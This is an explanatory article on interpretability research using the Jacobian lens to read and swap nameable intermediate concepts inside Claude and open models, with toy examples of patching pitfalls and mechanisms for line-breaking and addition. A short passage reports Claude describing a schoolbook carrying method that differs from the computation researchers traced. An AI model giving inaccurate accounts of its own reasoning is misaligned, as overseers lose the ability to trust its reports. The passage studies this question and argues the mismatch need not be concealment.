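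### Two toy networks

Suppose a prompt about a spider gives m = 1 and r = 1, a prompt about an ant gives m = −1 and r = −1, and zero stands for neither animal. Let s be the score of "8" minus the score of "6", so the network answers "8" when s is positive and "6" when s is negative.

In the first network, s = 4m, and the intermediate travels only through m. In the second, s = 3m + r, so r carries a spare copy. Here is what each does with the spider prompt:

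| Intervention | First network: s = 4m | Second network: s = 3m + r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, answers "8" | 4, answers "8" |
| Swap m to "ant" | −4, answers "6" | −2, answers "6" |
| Remove m | 0, a tie | 1, answers "8" |
| Change r to "ant", clamp m | 4, answers "8" | 2, answers "8" |

The swap shows that m is enough to redirect the answer in both networks, which in the second means that m outweighs the copy in r. But a successful swap doesn't prove that a network needs m, because the second network still gets the right answer when m is removed, while the first gives no answer.

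Clamping m also reveals the spare copy, but only through the score, which falls from 4 to 2. Counting flipped answers would show no difference between the networks. A spider prompt with r changed to "ant" and m clamped is in the same state as an ant prompt with "spider" swapped into m. So if swapping m flips the answer in both directions, changing r while m is clamped can never flip it, whatever the scores and however accurate r's copy is.

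The drop from 28% to 6% therefore shows that the remainder flips answers mostly through the J-space. It leaves open whether the remainder could produce the right answer without the J-space component.

### When removal gives the wrong answer

Removing m can leave the answer unchanged even if the network normally relies on m to produce it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work by McGrath and colleagues showing that normally idle components can take over when an experimenter disables another. Suppose a third toy network has s = 4m whenever m is present and s = 4r when m is zero. Removing m leaves the score at 4, so m looks unnecessary, even though the answer depends on m alone in an ordinary run.

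The network did not need m to get the right answer, but its usual computation used m. Use matters more than need when explaining how a model reached an answer on an ordinary run. Researchers can test for use by holding the later components at their undisturbed values, so that no backup starts up. Tanyel and Ayvaz do part of this by freezing all later attention patterns to see how much of an effect depends on attention heads changing where they attend. Removing both m and the suspected copy tests whether the copy preserved the correct answer.

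The opposite error happens when removing m breaks an answer that never depended on it. Zeroing a component can produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes, and this alone may disrupt later layers. The usual control is to make a similar change elsewhere in the model's activations and compare the effects. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position and compared the result with ablating random directions. They excluded vectors for the unmodified model's ten most likely next tokens, since ablating those might simply have stopped Claude from saying its answer.

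Random directions are a rather easy comparison, because later layers amplify them much less than they amplify J-lens vectors. A stricter test would replace m with its value from an unrelated prompt. This would remove the information about spiders but keep m within its normal range, though the new combination of m and r may still be unusual.

### Swaps that open a dormant route

Swaps can produce unusual activations too, and sometimes these lead to the answer the experimenter hoped for. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that returns its input x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

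Patching means copying all or part of an activation from one run into another. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in only the component of the x = 5 activation that lies along the diagonal between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. But the third unit, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The patch took part of the difference between the runs from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and moved it to the second, which is normally zero.

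They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. In their sentences, two people such as Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model act as if the names had come in the other order. This cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix erases, the effect shrank to 13.5%.

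In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations ordinarily vary in directions that the next matrix erases, so even a faithful direction can have a large erased part. For example, patching the third unit of the toy network gives an output of 5, but patching it without its erased part gives 1.8.

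That number comes from not rescaling the shortened direction to length one. Patching along the line that direction defines, which is the test Makelov and colleagues describe, gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The misleading diagonal also gives 5 under this test, because a network with a single output has only one direction that its output weights do not erase. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test can distinguish good directions from bad ones.

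The dispute over GPT-2 has more substance. Wu and colleagues point out that the patch changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so shifting nearly half the preference from one layer is a large effect. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. It is hard to see how such a direction could reveal anything the layer had learned.

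J-lens swaps act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think this problem is less likely because all information from earlier layers at that position must pass through it. A direction they trained there cut the preference for the right name by 140.7%, reversing it on average. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the relevant attention heads, the reduction was still 127.5%.

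Patching the whole residual stream, however, gave only 123.6%, less than patching the part alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, much as m and r contribute −6 and −2 to a total of −8 in the second toy network. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect tends to select such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained for the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

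Researchers compute J-lens vectors by averaging derivatives and do not train them to make swaps succeed, so training cannot inflate a swap's effect. The effect could still be too large, because a swap gives the new concept whatever strength the old one had, and Gurnee and colleagues sometimes doubled the size of the change. One control is to copy the whole activation at the same place from a run on a prompt that involves the new concept, and use its effect as the reference. If swapping in "ant" changed the answer more than copying the entire activation from a real ant prompt, the swap would be a poor guide to what the network normally does.

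### Directions that miss the concept or carry the answer

A failed swap or ablation is also ambiguous, because m contains only what the lens can find. Suppose the model's own direction for "spider" has a cosine of 0.6 with the J-lens vector. Removing the component along the J-lens vector lowers the reading along the model's own direction only from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so later layers may still be able to use the concept.

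Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of number words mostly failed. Before any intervention, the activations had only a weak component along the J-lens vectors for those words. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in verbalizable directions that differ from the ones the lens gives. Experimenters who measure this component first can at least tell when a failed swap will be hard to interpret.

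It also helps to show that the same swap, at the same positions, changes the answer to another question, as swapping "Spanish" for "French" did when Claude had to name an author. Researchers can then look for the concept's direction by a second method, such as averaging activations over prompts that hint at it. If the new direction changes the answer, they still have to check whether it disposes the model to say the word. If it does, the lens missed a verbalizable representation; if not, the computation may have used a non-verbalizable one.

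A successful swap can be misleading because concept vectors may overlap. The vector for "spider" may contain a little of "8", and the one for "ant" a little of "6", so swapping them might insert the new answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate or the answer at different depths. If the intermediate's vector worked only by carrying the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. This is good evidence that overlap with the answer doesn't generally explain the successful swaps, though it could still explain some of them.

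A further check is to test the same swap on several questions. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changes Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. If the "China" vector also encoded an answer, such as "Beijing", that could explain one of these changes. To explain all of them, the vector would have to encode every answer at once, and the model would still have to select the one that fits the question.

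## Reasoning steps that pass through nameable concepts

Researchers looked for unwritten reasoning steps in language models before the Jacobian lens existed. Yang and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), gave models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Completing this prompt takes two hops, from the song to Stevie Wonder and from him to his mother. They used the logit lens to measure how strongly the model's middle layers pointed to Wonder's name, then tested whether strengthening that signal brought the answer closer to the one the model gives when the prompt names him. On average, they found substantial evidence of the first hop but only moderate evidence of the second, and larger models improved only on the first.

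In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced which internal features contributed to its answer, "Austin". Features for Texas became active along the way, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so even in this simple case the model did not rely on the Texas step alone.

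The Texas features came from a large learned dictionary that the researchers labelled by hand, and nothing linked them to a disposition to say "Texas". Gurnee and colleagues instead started with the vectors that incline Claude to say a word and tested whether later steps of its reasoning depend on them.

### Changing a step that Claude never writes

For each prompt, the researchers first checked that the intermediate appeared in the J-lens readout of the middle layers. They then replaced its vector with an alternative at every position in the text and let the model finish. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. They did the same with several other kinds of reasoning.

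One prompt is the first line of a couplet, "The soldier marched into the night,". Before Claude writes any of the second line, the lens shows "fight", and Claude goes on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replace "fight" with "light", the line ends in "morning light". The swap directly makes Claude more disposed to say "light", but the researchers do not insert "morning". Since "morning" comes before the rhyme, Claude seems to have used the planned ending to choose the word that leads up to it. The common pairing of "morning" and "light" in English could explain this choice, but choosing words that go with the planned ending is a large part of planning a line.

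Another prompt asks in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"). Claude answers 大 ("big"), and its middle layers contain the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the English pair for "long" and "longer" changes the answer to 长, the Chinese for "long". The English vectors therefore affected what the answer meant, while something else kept it in Chinese. (The word "Chinese" also appears in the readout.)

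The researchers' claim that Claude "thinks in English" is less certain. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises two doubts in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The vectors for an English word and its Chinese counterpart probably overlap substantially, and English tokens may rank higher only because their vectors are longer.

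Claude also appears to hold decisions in verbalizable form. Gurnee and colleagues showed it a record of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. Claude had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with one letter. At the prompt's final full stop, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both versions named both strategies. Swapping these vectors between the two versions reversed both choices. Nanda found this example particularly compelling because he saw no good reason for a full stop to encode "switch" if the model were only predicting the next token.

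The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations, so the results are weak evidence of how often a swap works. To estimate the success rate, they tested 50 two-hop questions with known intermediates and picked each replacement at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the new intermediate became Claude's most likely next token. This happened in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Merely confusing the model would not explain these rates, because a confused model would rarely name the capital of one particular country.

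### Intermediate results in order

A longer calculation can show the order of the steps. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the natural intermediate results are 21 and 42. None of the three numbers appears in the readout in roughly the first third of the model. They then rise in the ranking together and separate only later. With the model's depth scaled from 0 to 100, 21 reaches first place around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

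The readout alone could reflect a by-product of some other calculation, so Gurnee and colleagues also patched activations from one run into another. They found that the intermediates affected the answer at the same depths where the lens had shown them. Nanda adds that the same bands of layers emerged when they used concept vectors computed from differences between average activations, without using the lens. He is more cautious about how sharply the steps separate, because the researchers measured only 25 evenly spaced layers, and a gap of eight on their scale is just two measurements.

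None of this reveals how Claude gets from 4 and 17 to 21, which is a separate question.

### Could the intermediate contain the answer?

Swapping the intermediate might work only because its vector overlaps with the answer's. Nanda considers a subtler version of this worry for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The vector for "Paris" might be close to the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. The model could then reach "Paris" by adding something like Frenchness, evoked by champagne, to "capital city", supplied by the question, without going through France as a step. Swapping "France" for "China" would still produce "Beijing", because it would replace Frenchness with Chineseness.

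Swapping vectors at different layers can help distinguish the two accounts. If the vectors for France and Paris are both mostly Frenchness, swapping either one should work about equally well at any layer. If the model first identifies the country and then looks up the capital, swapping the country should work better than swapping the answer at some earlier layers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such layers, since swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer. Nanda accepts this as evidence against both the additive account and simple overlap between the two vectors.

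Gurnee and colleagues plot this comparison only for the trials in which the swap succeeded, so it doesn't show how Claude answered the other questions. The comparison also uses a median, so the gap could have been small or absent on some prompts. The additive account could still be right for those.

### Which part of the representation carries the step

Swapping a J-lens vector shows that this vector matters, but the model might also represent China in other ways that matter just as much. Testing for these requires a representation that does not come from the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each intermediate by averaging activations over prompts that hint at it in different ways.

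They then split each probe into two parts. The first was the best approximation they could find using 25 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and it typically accounted for 10–15% of the probe's variance. The second was everything left over. They repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop prompts with each part separately:

| What the researchers exchanged | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Original J-lens vectors | 60% |
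| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The remainder held most of the variance but had less than half the effect. Each of these rates is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points, so chance does not explain the differences between 61%, 28% and 6%. The clamp held the coordinates of the token that names the concept, and of every token in the J-space part, at their undisturbed values. This removed most of the remainder's effect, so most of that effect had passed through the J-space.

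This is the best evidence in the paper that verbalizable representations carry the intermediate step, because the researchers found the probe without using the lens. However, a large share of the variance need not mean a large share of the information about China. Averaging activations also preserves whatever else the prompts about China have in common, such as a topic or a turn of phrase, and much of that presumably ends up in the remainder.

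The last 6% could come from a non-verbalizable route to the answer, or from related words that were not on the list of clamped tokens.

### Why some swaps fail

On Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, three in ten swaps did not produce the expected answer. Claude may have answered those questions without using the intermediate concept. The direct route from Dallas to Austin suggests this is possible.

One result makes this less likely as the main explanation. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over their widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. If 30% of the answers had come entirely from outside the J-space, about that many should have stayed correct. But such a broad ablation may also remove concepts that the prompt mentions, such as webs and legs, so it could also break a memorised association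 between those concepts and the number eight.

A swap can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that swaps on Gemma-3-4B, a small openly available model, work only in a narrow range of layers. The range starts where the lens can first read both words and ends at what the paper calls the handoff, by which point later positions have already retrieved the information. For example, the model gives "due" as the opposite of "undue", and swapping "undue" for "rural" changes the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12 the lens reads only formatting tokens at that position, and from layer 21 the later positions have already retrieved the word.

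Some pairs have no such window. The lens does not rank "comfortable" in its top five until layer 23, after the handoff, and swapping "comfortable" for "unfold" never yields "fold". The model evidently represents the word's meaning before the lens can detect it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts over many layers at once, so they were unlikely to miss an existing window, but their swaps would also have failed for a concept that the lens reads too late.

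A model can also undo a swap, as Wang and Reid observed in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. They studied Ouro, a small model that passes its activations through the same 48 layers four times. Swapping a concept in all of the last three passes succeeded in 38% of trials, compared with 21% for swapping it only in the second pass. When a swap in the second pass failed, the new answer typically rose to seventh place by the end of that pass and then fell to 44th, while the original answer returned to first. The later passes had recomputed the original content from the text.

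Swapping only in the fourth pass succeeded in 25% of trials. No later pass could undo these swaps, but by then the original answer was usually too well established to displace. A standard model such as Claude does not repeat its layers, but its later layers can attend to the clues in the prompt, so they might undo a swap made at an earlier layer. Gurnee and colleagues guarded against this by holding the swapped values in place across layers.

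The overall success rate does not distinguish between these causes, so 70% is not an estimate of how often Claude uses verbalizable intermediates. The true figure could be higher if the lens missed some intermediates, or lower if some successful swaps made the model use pathways it does not normally use.

### One concept, many operations

A two-hop swap shows that one later step uses one intermediate. A person who has worked out that a country is France can use that to answer different questions about France, and a model might likewise use the same representation for every such question. This would be flexible use, which means applying a piece of information to whatever operation the request calls for.

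A shared format would let a model write a nameable concept once for all the later steps that use it, which is a practical reason to expect such concepts to be verbalizable. If a model instead looked up capitals, languages and currencies from separate representations of each country, any step that identified a country would have to write it in several formats. Nanda compares the shared format to well-organised software, whose parts communicate through clear interfaces. He also expects exceptions. If only one circuit produces a concept and only one other circuit reads it, the two might use a private direction, and the concept could then have an ordinary name and still not be verbalizable.

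To test for a shared format, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that ask different questions about the same thing, such as the capital of France, the language most people speak there and the continent it is on. They then swapped "France" for "China" the same way in each prompt, and Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. Unlike the two-hop questions, these prompts name the concept, so they test whether later steps use it rather than whether Claude can infer it.

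The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four items, giving 12 swaps of one item for another per question and 192 in total. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of them (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

Country swaps were the most reliable, and number-word swaps did poorly. The strength of the original concept before the swap was a good predictor of success. The researchers measured this strength as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector, which was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

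The swap method partly explains these failures, because a swap gives the new concept only as much strength as the old one had. The failures therefore don't show that Claude handles small numbers in non-verbalizable form. The J-space also doesn't exclude numbers in general, since 21 and 42 both reached the top of the readout in the arithmetic prompt. However, Opus 4.5 had computed those numbers, while the failed swaps involved small numbers already given in Sonnet 4.5's prompt.

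Overlap between concepts also affects whether swapping them works. In Ouro, Wang and Reid found that the J-lens vectors for different countries have an average cosine of 0.36, compared with 0.67 for months. Replacing one unit-length vector with another moves the activation by √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. This distance is 1.13 for a typical pair of countries and 0.81 for a pair of months. About 30 of 48 country swaps succeeded whichever passes the researchers changed. None of the 48 month swaps succeeded when they changed only the second pass, and 12 succeeded when they changed only the fourth.

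Overlap can also make a swap less specific than it appears. *JLence*, a personal project that reimplements the method on small open models, applied the swap from France to China to a prompt about the capital of Germany. If the "France" vector stood for France alone, the answer should have stayed "Berlin". It did on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. But on Gemma-2-9b, the model that had responded best to the swap on questions about France, the probability of "Beijing" rose to 72%, as if the prompt had asked about China. One small project is weak evidence, but it illustrates why experimenters should check how a swap affects related concepts before concluding that the model used the labelled concept.

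Nanda has a tentative explanation for why the shared format lines up with words. The many circuits that read and write a concept have to use the same direction, but almost any direction would work. Each training example involves only a few of these circuits and may push them towards a fairly arbitrary direction. Over many examples, most of these pushes cancel out, but pushes towards the direction for saying the word accumulate because they recur across many contexts.

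### How the weights pass concepts on

If many later steps read the same vectors, the model's weights should show signs of it. The MLPs strongly amplify J-lens vectors, but this is weak evidence by itself because the lens tends to pick out directions whose effects grow. Gurnee and colleagues therefore added two comparisons. First, the MLPs did not similarly amplify the directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write to. Second, when the researchers sorted a sparse autoencoder's directions by how closely each aligns with the J-space, the MLPs amplified the top 1% the most and the bottom half about as much as random directions.

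The second comparison is better because the researchers found its directions without the lens. But they still used the lens to sort them, so the lens may favour directions with growing effects here too. In some layers, the best-aligned directions were amplified even more than the J-lens vectors. The researchers take this to mean that the lens only approximates the format the model uses.

For each attention head, Gurnee and colleagues passed J-lens vectors through the two matrices that determine what the head copies. They measured how much larger the output was than the output for a random direction, and whether the output for one word still resembled that word's vector more than the vectors for other words. A head that scores well on both measures can copy "France" from one position to another in a recognizable form. They selected the top 1% of heads in the middle layers.

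Some heads will score highest for any set of vectors, so the researchers repeated the search with control sets. One was the full set of J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves their lengths and the angles between them but destroys their match with the model's weights. Another was the output directions of neurons. The best heads for these two sets did clearly worse on both measures than the best heads for the original J-lens vectors.

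Switching off the selected heads changed the J-space much more than it changed Claude's predictions. In the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 tokens in the readout remained, compared with 86% when the researchers switched off random heads. Claude's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The selected heads therefore seem to move concepts from one part of the text to another, and most ordinary predictions do not depend on this movement. The researchers then tested Claude's reports of implanted thoughts and its descriptions of experience, so the link between these heads and two-hop reasoning is indirect.

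### Replications on other models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models. Nanda, who received an advance draft from Anthropic, repeated part of the work with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. They computed their lens from 25 prompts instead of a thousand, after the paper's tests had shown that even ten work almost as well.

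The multilingual results held, both for reading the intermediate and for swapping it, as did a test on prompts with typing errors. Swaps also weakly shifted which item Qwen reported, in the expected direction. Scores were poor on passages that evoke a concept without naming it, but Nanda counts this test as a success because his dataset accepted only one word per passage and the readouts often ranked suitable words fairly high. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, which he thinks may be due to a mistake of his or the model's weaker abilities.

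The two-hop result on Qwen is the most awkward. Swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. In Claude, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, which counted against the additive account. Qwen did not show this pattern. Nanda attributes this to his questions, because the facts Qwen knew well enough to use were often pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may have a simple linear relation. That explanation is plausible but untested. Nanda says he has replicated the paper's core claims, and he considers the case for some internal store of intermediate results overwhelming. But his experiments do little to confirm that a model works through two-hop questions one step at a time.

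Wang and Reid ran J-lens swaps on the same Qwen model. The new answer ranked first on 52% of two-hop prompts, a high rate given that the model answers only 63% of them correctly without a swap. Swaps across different operations succeeded in 42% of 192 trials, almost the same as Claude's 40%. The swaps therefore transfer to another company's model, but these results do not resolve Nanda's question of whether the intermediate takes effect before the answer.

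Ablation had a milder effect on Qwen. When Wang and Reid removed the J-lens vector for the concept that a prompt asks about, 72% of the previously correct answers stayed correct, compared with 100% when they removed the vector for an unrelated word. Removing the ten vectors that best reconstruct each activation left 64% correct, compared with 97% for random vectors. Qwen's answers therefore depend partly on the J-space. The prompts named the concept, and later layers may have recovered it from the text or used another representation of it.

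The researchers asked two small looped models, Ouro and Huginn, which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. With each pass, the intermediate concept "Italy" became active at more places in the model, while the wrong answer "euro" peaked in the second pass and then declined. Huginn answered "the Euro", and "Italy" hardly appeared in its readouts. Two-hop swaps also worked least often on Huginn, at 6%. It answered only 28% of those questions correctly without any intervention, so there was often no two-step process for a swap to redirect.

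Evidence from smaller models is patchier. On a two-hop question about the Eiffel Tower, *JLence* reports that "Paris" reached the top of the J-lens readout in Gemma-2-9b six layers earlier than with the logit lens, with "France" just below it in the same layers. The additive account would also predict this result, since the country and the capital appear together. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. However, the study scored each lens on how well it predicted the model's next token, not on whether it revealed an intermediate step. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the next few tokens, which is a bigger problem for a method meant to detect what a model may say later. The study included no two-hop questions or swaps, so it does not show whether GPT-2 uses verbalizable intermediates.

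Readouts are now easy to check. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced J-lenses for 12 models on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the internals of language models.

Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese phrases as single tokens, such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). Nanda's team also found that several of these phrases appeared in the readout when the text was ambiguous, for instance at an unexpected line break in what had looked like prose. Words such as "song" or "poem" followed soon after. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the phrases became less prominent. They may represent an operation the model is about to carry out, working out what kind of text it is reading, whereas "spider" and "21" are results it has already reached.

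To test whether the phrases matter, the team pushed activations away from these vectors. Qwen normally points out the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in one example after the intervention it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Across the prompts tested, it recognised puns, rhymes and wordplay less often. Nanda calls the finding preliminary, and the tests used only two prompts of each kind. Removing the vectors, which changes the activations less than pushing away from them, had little effect. The results therefore suggest that these phrases can influence how Qwen interprets a sentence, but not that Qwen needs them to interpret it.

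## Computations carried out without nameable concepts

The J-lens readout for "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" shows that Claude reaches 21 on the way to its answer, but not how it adds 4 and 17. To find out how a model gets from one nameable result to the next, researchers have to trace the geometry of the activations and how the layers change it. They have done this in some detail for two small skills, breaking lines of text at a fixed width and adding two numbers.

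### Counting characters to the end of a line

To continue text with lines of roughly equal width, a model has to start a new line when the next word no longer fits. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to learn how long each token is and keep a running total. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

The model adds up the lengths of the tokens in the current line. It represents the total as a point on a curve that bends through a few dimensions, rather than as a single quantity that grows, and the point moves along the curve as the line gets longer. Different features become active on different stretches of the curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how far it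 is to the end of the line.

A toy example shows why a curve is useful. Suppose the model stored the count n as n times a fixed direction, and the line width w in the same way. An attention head compares vectors by their inner products, so its score would be proportional to n × w. For a width of 40, the score would grow steadily as the line got longer, with nothing to distinguish counts near 40.

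Now suppose the counts lie on a circle, 3.6 degrees apart, so that 100 characters make a full turn. The inner product of the points for n and w is cos(3.6° × (w − n)), which is largest when n equals w. If the head's matrices also rotate the count by 18 degrees, the score becomes

cos(3.6° × (w − n − 5)).

This is largest five characters before the end of the line, which makes it a useful warning.

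A single circle gives an imprecise warning, because a count five characters from the peak still scores 0.95. Adding a second circle, with a full turn every 20 characters, makes the warning sharper, because five characters are a quarter turn on this circle and its score falls to 0. Counts of 15 and 35 fall at the same point on the fast circle but at different points on the slow one, so the model needs both to distinguish them. The score is also the same at equal distances on either side of its peak, so the model would need several heads with different rotations to work out the distance.

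The model must then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Suppose 6 characters remain and the next word, with its space, takes 9. If the model stored both numbers along the same direction, it would have only their total, 15, which is also the total when 9 characters remain and the word takes 6 and fits. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that the model stores its estimates of these numbers along directions at right angles. A straight boundary then separates the cases that call for a line break from those that don't, and one weighted sum is enough to tell which side a case is on. Here the sum is 9 − 6 = 3, which is positive, so the model breaks the line.

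The researchers tested this account by intervening on the activations. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting mechanism. Many mechanisms would break ordinary lines correctly, but few would also fail on these sequences, so the illusions help identify which mechanism the model uses.

The curve is probably an incomplete account of how the model breaks lines. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested an idealised version of it, a helix. Removing the helix at layer 5 had little effect within the study's usual range of line widths, though errors grew as the lines got wider. Over counts from 20 to 300, the helix explained only 18% of the variance it was meant to capture. The study then trained the model to break lines more accurately. Training it to place its counts on the helix gave an average error of 7.3 characters, compared with 8.4 for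 an evenly spaced straight line. Training on the task itself reduced the error to 4.6, but the fit to the helix hardly changed, at 19%. A curve therefore seems to be a better format than a straight line, but a model can improve at the task without moving closer to this particular curve.

This mechanism does not require the model to be disposed to say "thirty-four". In later Claude models, number words do not appear in the J-lens readout while the models wrap lines, and swapping them does not change where the lines break.

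### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36 + 59". They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit using what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

If the first path estimates 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, and the next nearest, 85, is seven away. The estimate can be up to four too high or too low without changing the answer. But an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, so a model that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten.

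*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that GPT-J and two other mid-sized models represent a number by its position on several circles at once, along with a component that grows with the number. Two of the circles have periods of 10 and 100. On the first, every number with the same last digit sits at the same angle, so an angle could represent "ends in 6". On the second, the numbers from 0 to 99 are spread over one full turn, so an angle could represent "about 92".

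To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, like moving the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the two numbers are at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

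The model cannot do this just by adding the two vectors, because the sum of two vectors of equal length points to the average of their angles. It needs products, as in the school formula

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

For the circle with period 10, this gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) = −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. The nonlinear parts of the layers can approximate these products.

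The model can then score each candidate answer by how well it matches the result on both circles:

| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 94 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The fast circle rules out the neighbours of 95, and the slow circle rules out other numbers that end in 5. Similarly, one path in Claude finds the last digit and the other finds the rough size. But the two studies used different models and methods, so the resemblance does not prove that Claude adds angles.

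### The method that the model describes

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95 for 36 + 59, it said it had used the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The paths the researchers traced contain no carrying step. The rough estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

A natural explanation for the mismatch is that Claude learned to explain sums from texts in which people describe carrying digits, but learned to do sums in a single pass by predicting answers. That training rewarded any method that worked, so the two skills need not be related.

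Claude may have taken the question as a request for a justification, and carrying is a good justification of 95, so its explanation doesn't show that it was hiding its method. One wrong explanation also doesn't show that explanations never depend on the mechanism. To test whether they do, researchers could disable one of the two paths, let the model reach its answer another way, and see whether its explanation changes.

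The forum post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes a similar failure in models that have to explain the reasoning behind their moves. It also mentions research in which models could report how much weight they had learned to give to different factors. Models can therefore sometimes describe what training has taught them to do, so the sum example is not a reason to dismiss every such report.

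### Missing words, unreportable formats and procedures

A model may be unable to put part of its computation into words because the language has no word for it, because the information is in a format that does not lead the model to produce the word, or because that part is a procedure rather than a piece of information. A method that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for the others, though researchers often treat them as one.

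Many of the directions, or features, that a sparse autoencoder finds have no matching word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measures how closely each feature is tied to particular words by passing it through the J-lens and calculating the excess kurtosis of the token scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest. One feature, for numeric limits and ranges, reached 20.9, higher than about 99.9% of features. Its top tokens were "limit" and its equivalents in other languages. It became active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where Claude was not about to say "limit".

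Another feature activates on the loop variable in code that counts down. English has no single word for this, and the feature's kurtosis was only 0.3. Most features have low kurtosis, and these mostly track syntax and bookkeeping. After the researchers excluded features that mainly predict the next token, the share of features above their threshold peaked at about 15% of the dictionary.

These figures describe the autoencoder's features, which do not always match the model's own representations. The researchers acknowledge that a single feature may combine a part inside the J-space with a part outside it. Features tied to words also tend to activate more strongly than average but, in much of the network, less often, so their share of the dictionary does not measure their share of the model's computation.

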